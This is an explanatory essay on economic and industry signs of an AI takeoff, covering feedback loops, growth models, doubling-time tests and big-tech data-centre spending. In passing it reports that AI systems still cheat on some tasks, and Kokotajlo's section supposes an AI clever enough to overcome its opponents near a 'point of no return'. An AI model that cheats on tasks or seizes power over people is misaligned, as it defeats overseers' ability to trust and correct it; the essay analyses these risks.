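# Economic and industry signs that an AI takeoff has begun

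## What an AI takeoff is and why the economy might show it

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence speeds up sharply because AI contributes to its own improvement or production. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument was purely theoretical for decades, but it now has supporting data from inside AI companies and from ordinary economic statistics.

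A takeoff requires AI progress to speed up. AI helping to build AI is not enough, since computer chips have long run the software that engineers use to design better chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies already have some version of this loop and report that it speeds up their research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a stronger case, in which AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in the number of researchers, computing power or any other outside input. A takeoff also includes acceleration that needs ever more chips and money, provided that AI helps to make the chips or earn the money. In some mathematical models, AI's abilities become infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this; the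 models are meant to describe only the period before some limit applies.

In December 2026 the question is practical, because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023 they could only complete tasks that take a few seconds. At Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable models), AI did 1% of research and development work on its own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% in August. AI systems still cheat on some tasks and fail some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

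### Three feedback loops

The fastest feedback loop is in software. AI systems find better algorithms, write training code and prepare data. The resulting models are better at this work and cheaper to run, so the company in effect has a larger research staff for the next round. It can start using the new models almost immediately, on chips it already has.

Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists summarise this balance with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research and *r* is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce produces improvements that more than double it again, so progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and below 1 it slows. Chan and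 colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain, because the estimates rest on limited historical data and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce explosive progress.

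AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three responses:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

Capability here means what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone pays for it. The economists set the first factor at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the last at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between the computing power used in training and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of AI test results. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

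The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost from AI after its models had gained 16 points, which is about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). The engineers' own estimate is very likely too high, so the actual gain per point may be even lower. But the gain per point was probably rising over that period, so the most recent points probably added more than the 9% average, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

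In a second loop, AI helps to design better chips and make them more cheaply, and the added computing power trains and runs more AI. In its guide *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than for the software one. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. The chip loop is much slower than the software loop, however, because most hardware improvements require years of manufacturing and construction. Ord calls the time needed to go once round a loop its generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Even the software loop's generation time is far from zero, since a single large training run can take three months or more.

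In the production loop, AI-run factories and robots build more machines, power plants and data centres, which then help build even more. This cannot happen today because machines need people to work with them. A firm can reinvest its profits in a second factory, but it cannot produce more workers to staff it. Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input replaces another. When it is below one, a shortage of either input limits what the other can produce. The evidence suggests it is no higher than one for machines and labour.

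Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through the opposite extreme, in which machines replace workers perfectly. Total output is then

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B measure how productive each is. A also has a plain meaning: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With A fixed, the economy saves part of its output, turns the savings into machines and grows exponentially, and quickly unless A or saving is very low. If better technology also raises A, the growth rate itself keeps climbing. The workers' share of income, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero in both cases. 80,000 Hours cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 brings growth in total output to 30% a year.

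Most of the disagreement over these figures is about their premise. If there are enough tasks that robots cannot do or are not legally allowed to do, labour stays scarce and the production loop never starts. Limited natural resources could also slow the loop. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income, automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold, but the growth rate then levels off instead of rising for ever.

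The loops can also reinforce one another. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone is enough to transform growth, whereas automating research alone may not be. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*), full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors sends growth towards infinity within six years. The model is simple and fitted to recent trends in AI, so the result is better evidence about how the loops interact than about when growth would take off.

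Outside observers can more easily detect the loops that require more purchases. A software loop can run inside one company, on chips already installed, and leave few traces in public statistics. Chips and robots require purchase orders, building sites and electricity contracts. 80,000 Hours describes two camps that disagree about which loop will dominate. One expects a burst of software progress lasting three to twelve months, while daily life looks much as before. The other expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. Economic data would be useful to an observer in the slower case, but in the faster case only the series that move first would help.

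### From expectations to total output

Signs of a takeoff would appear at nine connected stages: expectations, investment, compute, capability, use inside AI companies, sales, prices and wages, productivity, and total output.

The chain starts with expectations. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of their budgets from investors hoping for future returns, rather than from current revenue. The companies put this money into capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Once these are running, they supply compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. More compute, together with better algorithms, raises capability.

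The company that trains a new model usually uses it first for its own research. This use is hard to see from outside because a company does not record a sale when its engineers use its own product. OpenAI gave one of the few public figures in July 2026, when it said the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Sales follow once customers get access. As customers buy AI output instead of human work, or alongside it, this should affect the price of cognitive services (paid work done mainly by thinking, such as translation, programming and legal drafting) and the wages of the people who provide them. If firms then produce more per hour of work, productivity rises. Total output changes last, although economists disagree about whether it might change earlier.

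The chain also forms a loop, because revenue from AI pays for more compute and a rising share price makes it cheaper to raise money for data centres. Cunningham and colleagues regard this economic loop as obviously under way. They point out that it can operate within a single firm, because a company whose models improve sells more and can afford more chips, even if national output hardly changes.

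Any of these links can fail, so a change in one data series is weak evidence of a takeoff. If investors are wrong, spending could surge without a surge in capability. Capability may also grow unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI software, from broad ones, which add to economic output. AI could improve rapidly at tasks with quickly checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, while most of the economy changes little. That would count as a takeoff in AI progress, but an observer who looked only at national output would miss it.

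### Signs that lead and signs that lag

Recession forecasters have long sorted economic series by timing. The Conference Board is the business research group that compiles the best-known American indexes. Its *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* divides series into leading, coincident and lagging groups. Leading series change direction before the economy as a whole does, coincident series at about the same time, and lagging series afterwards.

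Building permits for new homes are a leading sign, since builders apply for them before they hire anyone or pour concrete. The number of people on company payrolls is a coincident sign. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in March* (2026) lists both series. The average length of unemployment is a lagging sign, because firms wait until a recovery is well under way before they hire people who have been out of work for a long time. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index January 2022 Technical Notes* (2022) lists it among the lagging indicators.

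The same sorting works for signs of a takeoff, with AI capability in place of the business cycle. Leading signs move before capability grows, and lagging signs move after it. The chain implies that orders for data centres should lead, use of AI inside AI companies should move at about the same time as capability, and wages, productivity and total output should lag. Leading signs give more warning but are less reliable. The Conference Board calls false signals "inevitable" and gives weight to a change only if it is large, lasts for some time and shows up across many components.

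Recession forecasters can test their indexes against many past recessions. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* says that the leading index turns about seven months ahead of the economy, a figure that comes from this record. No AI takeoff has run its course, so the expected order of its signs comes from theory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* therefore sets aside the more speculative leading signs and follows direct measures of economic impact. In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Because these measures should move late, that finding is stronger evidence against an economic transformation already under way than against a takeoff in its early stages.

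### The economic terms

Nominal growth is growth in the value of what a firm or country produces, measured at current prices. Real growth removes the effect of price changes, so it measures growth in quantity. The gap between the two is usually a few percentage points, but in AI it is much larger. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year. Output grew faster than spending because each dollar bought far more computing and each unit of computing did far more.

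Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured inputs, including labour and machines, do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics primer *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares two crews that each dig a mile of trench a day, one with ten people using shovels and the other with two people using an excavator. The second crew has five times the labour productivity, but if the excavator costs as much as eight workers, the two crews have the same total factor productivity.

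The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital, and not to workers. It also connects the two kinds of productivity. In a simplified form of the equation in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, which leaves out changes in workers' skills:

labour productivity growth ≈ total factor productivity growth + capital share × growth in capital per hour worked

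A boom in data centres can therefore raise labour productivity through the last term alone, even if nobody has become better at turning inputs into output.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year is (1 + *g*)ᵀ times its original size after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% a year, close to the long-run pace of productivity growth in rich countries, the answer is 0.693/0.0198, or about 35 years. At 30% it is 0.693/0.262, or about 2.6 years. Over the 35 years in which the first economy doubles, the second grows nearly ten-thousandfold.

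Growth of 30% a year is a common benchmark because it is roughly ten times the world economy's usual rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses "explosive" for growth an order of magnitude faster than current rates. A stricter definition also requires the growth rate to keep rising, so that each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. Steady 30% growth would not meet this definition, because the economy would keep doubling every 2.6 years.

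## Choosing the event to look for

People who say that a takeoff has begun may mean any of three events. The first is that AI research has started to speed itself up inside the companies that do it. The second is that the AI sector (the firms that sell AI, together with the chips and data centres behind it) has started to grow explosively. The third is that the whole economy has started to grow much faster than it has in modern times. These events could come years apart, and one could happen without the others.

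The choice of event can greatly change a forecast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures a takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of the tasks in some area to the point where it could do all of them. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years for cognitive work across the world economy, but only about a 30% chance for AI research alone. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first, so by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, the automation of research is further along and progress is already fast.

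Each event would also show up in different data. AI companies hold the best evidence that research is speeding itself up: how much research AI does on its own, how much compute it uses, and how quickly software becomes more efficient. Outsiders can see test scores, but these also rise when companies train larger models. Explosive growth in the AI sector would appear in company accounts, chip orders and measures of quality-adjusted output. Faster growth in the whole economy would appear in national accounts, which come out late and combine AI with everything else people buy.

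Data on one event can be a misleading sign of another. For example, building many data centres could raise national output even if research gets no faster.

### Christiano's doubling test

Definitions of takeoff used to rely on how long it lasted. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. This doesn't specify when a takeoff starts or ends. The best-known test, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", instead compares how quickly world output doubles. By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19% a year,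 and output that doubles in eight years grows by 9%.

"Slow" is a confusing word here, because a slow takeoff in this sense changes the economy earlier than a fast one. Christiano expected very powerful AI to bring growth of perhaps 50% a year, probably some years before even stronger systems brought 100%.

The argument assumes that developers can usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. Christiano thought the best counterargument was that humans have far more power over the world than chimpanzees, despite having similar brains. If AI just short of human level were as useless for science as a chimpanzee, AI's economic effects would arrive all at once. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI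 useful. Companies now earn large sums from AI that falls short of human experts, which supports his reply but doesn't show that such AI can double world output.

Even smooth progress can fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that if AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it may hardly affect total output until just before it dominates. A reply to that post, apparently by Christiano, considers the case where AI replaces human work perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was only 1/81, so the total was barely above 1. With some ordinary growth in human output, the economy has more than doubled over those four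 years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only 0.5, and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. Over the previous four years, the total has risen by only about half, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI progress was as smooth as in the other case.

The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%, but nearly all of that probability is on takeoffs that only just count as fast. People and AI will probably complement each other to some extent, and chips will take time to build, both of which slow the takeoff. But a much larger share of AI than of people may work on AI research, which would speed it up. If half of all AI output went into research, progress could speed up noticeably when AI was equivalent to millions of workers rather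 than billions, at which point world output would hardly have changed.

The bigger problem is that the result comes too late. The test can identify a slow takeoff only after four years of growth averaging 19% a year, and a fast one only after a year in which the world economy doubles. By then the change would be obvious without a test. The eight-year version is more useful as a warning, since growth of 9% a year is already far outside modern experience.

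### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks world output is overrated as a measure of takeoff in any form. Growth is an effect of AI capabilities, so it lags behind them. He compares forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Like faster economic growth, this would be an effect of AI capability, but it could depend on different abilities and follow them after a different delay. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but the system is still clever enough to overcome its opponents. In another, robots and self-driving cars take years to spread while research advances quickly, and world growth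 jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still growing roughly as it had since antiquity, and growth did not speed up much until about 1850. A decisive shift in power therefore came well over a century before the economic acceleration.

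The example shows that power and output can change separately, but it is weak evidence about which would change first with AI. Ships and guns helped Europeans conquer territory, and steam engines and factories later raised growth. A general AI system could do both kinds of work, so the two changes might happen closer together. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

Christiano remained unconvinced. In a conversation Kokotajlo later described, he argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could release a system and have it speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived.

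Anthropic's rapid shift to automated research in 2026 supports this inside AI companies, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's measures showed no decisive sign of a similar change in the wider economy. A short development cycle helps the seller, but the buyer may still have to retrain staff, change procedures or build a factory. With earlier technologies, such delays held back measured productivity for years. The reply is also weakest if AI research speeds up, which is the case that matters most, because each generation of AI then has less time to spread before the next one replaces it, and output falls further behind capability.

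Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a good reason not to wait for GDP when looking for danger or faster research, but a weaker objection to using GDP to tell whether the economy itself has changed. Small economic effects so far are also no evidence that AI capability will jump suddenly. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* points out that they fit equally well with gradual progress that has little economic effect.

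### How one event leads to the next

Faster research has to sustain itself before it can carry much else along. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives two conditions for this when the number of researchers and chips is fixed:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here λ is how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The first condition concerns efficiency, with η measuring how strongly better technology raises the amount of research each chip can do. The second concerns capability, where μ measures how quickly AI takes over tasks that only humans could do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both conditions must hold. If AI is efficient but cannot do certain tasks, research is delayed until people do them. A fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly if AI is capable but inefficient.

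The paper's central estimate for the efficiency condition is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Its estimate for the capability condition is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, so past data don't settle whether both conditions hold. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, which makes it the more informative series to watch.

These conditions assume that a company can always make use of more researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must design, install and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar limits, since some experiments must wait for the results of others. If methods for dividing up the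 work improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, these limits do not slow the explosion. If the methods improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer or level off into steady growth. Economists have barely begun to measure which is more likely.

A temporary burst of research could still matter a lot. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even if research later slowed, the burst could lead to machines that do other kinds of work sooner, and firms would have a strong reason to buy more chips.

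How far the rest of the economy speeds up depends on the tasks that AI cannot do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these "weak links". In their model people or machines can perform each task, but production needs all of the tasks. Leaving out differences in the importance of tasks and a general productivity term, total output is

Y = (∫ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ − 1)), with σ < 1

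where Yᵢ is the output of task i. Take σ = ½, which makes Y the harmonic mean of the task outputs, and let every task start with an output of 1. If machines then do half the tasks in unlimited quantities, total output only doubles. It quadruples if the workers from those tasks move to the remaining ones.

The speed of automation therefore matters more than how good the machines are at the tasks they already do. Trammell and Korinek show that, when machines are plentiful, growth is steady if a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. With σ = ½, automating 1% of them a year gives growth of about 2%, and automating 12% gives about 30%.

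History supports the idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American business had stayed as it was in 1950, there would have been essentially no growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. In their projections, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. The gain up to 2040 is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

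Jones and Tonetti also compare three long-run outcomes. In one, automation continues until income becomes infinite. In another, people always perform a few tasks, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at them. In the third, capital and labour keep constant shares of income. Output per person follows nearly the same path in all three for 75 years, so decades of output data might not be enough to tell which one is under way. However, the projection relies on the historical pace of automation, which a takeoff might change. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, and they warn that their figures will change.

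At the opposite extreme, machines can do everything and there are no weak links. Trammell and Korinek had already shown that automating production alone brings rapid growth. To see what happens when machines also do research, they write

Y ∝ AKᵅ and growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines. The exponents α and ξ measure how strongly output and research respond to more machines. If people invest a constant share of output, K grows in proportion to Y, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Putting this into the second equation shows that the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(ξ/(1 − α) − β). It keeps rising as technology improves if

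ξ/(1 − α) > β

The term 1/(1 − α) represents the economic loop, in which more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. In a competitive economy, α is also the capital share, which is now about one third. Suppose ξ is a third of β, in line with the low estimates of research returns that Trammell and Korinek cite for the economy as a whole. The condition then holds only if α exceeds two thirds, so it is not met today. Full automation raises α towards 1, so growth would become explosive even with these low research returns.

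Davidson and colleagues extend the condition to many fields of research. Progress in one field can help research in another, and higher output can pay for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. The simplest case has two fields, software and hardware. Let *s* be how much progress in software speeds up software research, divided by how quickly software ideas become harder to find, and let *h* be the same ratio for hardware. Let *p* and *q* be the corresponding ratios for hardware's effect on software and software's effect on hardware. All four include the extra research that higher output pays for. Either field explodes by itself if its own ratio is above 1. If both are below 1, the two can still explode together when

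p × q > (1 − s)(1 − h)

With s = 0.8, h = 0.5 and both cross-effects at 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.10, so growth is explosive even though neither field would grow explosively on its own. This is how the simulation can reach a singularity with so little automation outside software.

Davidson and colleagues' result looks incompatible with the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti project, but both models can include bottlenecks. In the Davidson model, bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough. The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks, which people can measure long before total output changes.

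### A definition and threshold for each event

AI research is speeding itself up when AI progress accelerates by more than growth in computing power and research staff can explain. A reasonable threshold is a doubling of the usual pace of software efficiency gains, sustained for two consecutive half-years. Efficiency usually triples each year, so at double the pace it would increase ninefold. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so an observer should compare a series only with its own past values. Waiting longer than a year would give a more reliable answer, but the fastest proposed takeoffs would be over by then.

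The sign to look for in the AI sector is a growth rate that rises as the sector gets larger because AI's earnings or its work help to expand it. High growth alone is not enough, since quality-adjusted AI output already multiplies every year, and many young industries grow quickly from a small base but normally slow as they get larger. One possible threshold is two successive doublings of annual sales, each faster than the one before, once sales exceed 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion. A sector of that size that tripled every year would match today's world economy in just over four years, so the threshold leaves some time to respond. Only sales to final customers should count, because otherwise the same dollar could appear as revenue for the AI company, the data centre it rents and the chipmaker.

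The whole economy has changed pace when world output, adjusted for inflation, grows by more than 9% a year for two successive years, excluding any rebound from a slump. That is about three times the usual rate, and Kokotajlo also uses 9% as the mark of a noticeable acceleration. Growth in the richest countries should rise sharply too, because poorer countries have sometimes grown this fast by adopting existing technology. William Nordhaus's tests, which also examine income shares and the capital stock, could support the finding. The threshold for explosive growth is higher, at 30% a year, and the growth rate must still be rising when the economy reaches it.

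## Reading capital spending and orders for data centres

Capital expenditure should be a leading sign, because this year's orders partly determine how much compute is available for training a year or two later. Spending also reflects what well-informed firms expect. The largest cloud companies see how fast customers fill new data centres, and several of them train frontier models, so they also know how unreleased systems perform. They would lose a great deal of money if they built data centres and the demand never came. Higher spending still does not guarantee more capable AI, since extra compute may bring smaller gains than before and well-informed firms can all make the same mistake.

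### Spending, guidance, commitments and estimates

A firm reports its past capital spending in the cash-flow statement of its quarterly report, about a month after the quarter ends. This figure is the hardest to dispute, but it indicates future capacity only as far ahead as the equipment takes to bring into use. Guidance is management's own forecast, usually for the current year, so it covers twelve months in January and only two by the end of October. A firm can easily revise it. Signed commitments, such as leases on unfinished data centres and contracts to buy chips, extend several years ahead and are expensive to break. Analysts' estimates usually extend to the next calendar year and don't commit anyone to spending.

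Capital spending and orders can diverge widely, as they did at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2026. Its quarterly capital expenditure rose 44% between the first and third quarters, from $35.7 billion to $51.4 billion. Its purchase commitments almost tripled in the six months to the end of September, from $332 billion to $924 billion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) also reports $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started, up from about $76 billion in March. The commitments suggest far more building than the spending so far does, but they run past 2031 and include electricity, video rights and chips that Alphabet plans to sell to other companies, so they are not a direct measure of data centre construction.

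### The record since 2022

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the capital expenditure of the five American firms that account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Its figures up to 2025 come from the firms' annual reports. The October guidance below comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally that covers all of these firms except Oracle. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

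| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, spring forecast | 2026, October guidance | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| **Four-firm total** | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 690 | 720–740 | 985 |
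| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| **Five-firm total** | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | – | 1,090 |
| Five firms, share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | – | 3.4% |
| Five firms, share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | – | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | – | 19.2% |

The shares are approximate because they compare the firms' worldwide spending with the American economy. They also include some spending that is not on AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, robots and satellites. But the table leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and a group of smaller companies that rent out AI computing, which together spent about $41 billion in 2025.

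Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion in capital spending by the four firms other than Oracle in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and 84% from a year earlier. Their total for the first nine months was over $515 billion. Guidance for the full year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October. According to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. The lower guidance therefore does not suggest weaker demand.

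Checking company filings resolves many disagreements between published figures. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, gives Amazon's 2025 spending as $128 billion, against $132 billion in the table. Both numbers are in Amazon's annual report. The company paid $131.8 billion for property and equipment, and the lower figure subtracts the $3.5 billion it got back from sales of these assets and from incentives.

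A more serious problem is that the five-firm total overstates growth in 2026, which appears to be 98%. The 2025 column covers Microsoft's financial year to June 2025 and Oracle's to May 2025, while the 2026 column covers roughly the calendar year, so about eighteen months of growth at those two firms is counted as twelve. Rebuilding calendar 2025 from the quarterly figures in Wachter and Wachter's appendix adds about $30 billion to that year and lowers growth in 2026 to about 83%. Leases also make it hard to compare one series with another. Microsoft's filing shows $19.4 billion of cash spending in the third quarter of 2025, whereas Fitzgerald's growth rates imply about $35 billion, probably because his tally includes leased equipment. It is therefore safer to measure growth within one series than to splice two together.

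No firm has given a dollar figure for its 2027 spending, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Wachter and Wachter based their $1,090 billion estimate on leases, customer contracts and recent trends. In September, Goldman Sachs strategists forecast $1.2 trillion for the five largest American cloud firms, compared with a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). The research firm TrendForce forecasts $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 for nine companies, four of them Chinese, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

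### What the spending implies about AI

Wachter and Wachter use this record to estimate how much more productive the firms believe AI has become. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity and α is the capital share, set at one third. Once in a while the AI sector has a boom that multiplies z by some factor B. The boom creates no new data centres, so the existing ones suddenly earn more. Firms then build until an extra dollar of capital earns only what it costs. That cost is the return investors require, r, plus the rate at which capital loses its value, δ:

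α(z/K)^(1 − α) = r + δ

If r and δ stay the same, the left side has to return to its old value, so K must rise by the same factor as z. Firms therefore want B times as much capital after the boom as they did before it. This calculation doesn't require knowing r, because r cancels.

Firms publish their spending and not the capital they want, so a further step is necessary. The model treats the $155 billion spent in 2022 as just enough to replace old equipment. If AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year, the stock at that point was 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. That money has to cover one year of depreciation on the old stock, the expansion itself, and three years of depreciation on the larger stock:

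2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B]

Solving for B gives (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75, or about 2.7. If the firms had kept spending $155 billion a year, B would have been exactly 1, meaning no boom.

The 2027 estimate makes up 44% of the total, but the factor is still 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matches the 2026 forecast. It falls to 2.2 if AI capital loses 15% of its value a year, which is plausible because buildings and power equipment outlast chips. Higher prices could lower it further, because the model counts every dollar as extra capacity. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that more expensive components account for part of the increase, and Meta gave the same reason for raising its guidance in April.

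To project GDP from the boom, the model assumes a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2028 and 2029.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Addition to GDP | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives the same range, 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, but its introduction puts the top scenario at about 40. That scenario seems to reach about 40% in 2030 and 58% only some years later. The AI sector starts at 3.1% of output, and three booms multiply its output about 19.5 times once capital has caught up. The gain is then 0.031 × 18.5, or about 57%, which rounding and a small allowance for later booms bring to 58%. But the paper assumes that from 2029 firms close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital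 each year. With the capital they would have in 2030, the production function gives about 40%. The abstract's long-term growth rate of about 7% a year is the expected rate for the AI sector, and the whole economy would approach it only as AI came to produce nearly everything.

The investment data support only the first row of the table. The other two follow from the 50% probability, which the economists chose because it represents the most uncertainty possible. Even the moderate figure is large compared with earlier work. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who added up the tasks that AI could take over, expected total factor productivity to rise by about 0.7% over ten years. But a single jump in productivity is not a takeoff, and it does not show whether AI helped to cause the jump or will help to cause the next one.

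### Other explanations for the same spending

The calculation assumes that the productivity gain has already happened, but firms may instead be building for a gain they expect. In the same model, a 50% chance of a nearly fivefold boom next year would justify the same expansion even if no boom had begun. The expansion is therefore hard to use as a measure of how productive AI is now, but it can serve as a leading sign if the firms' expectations are sound.

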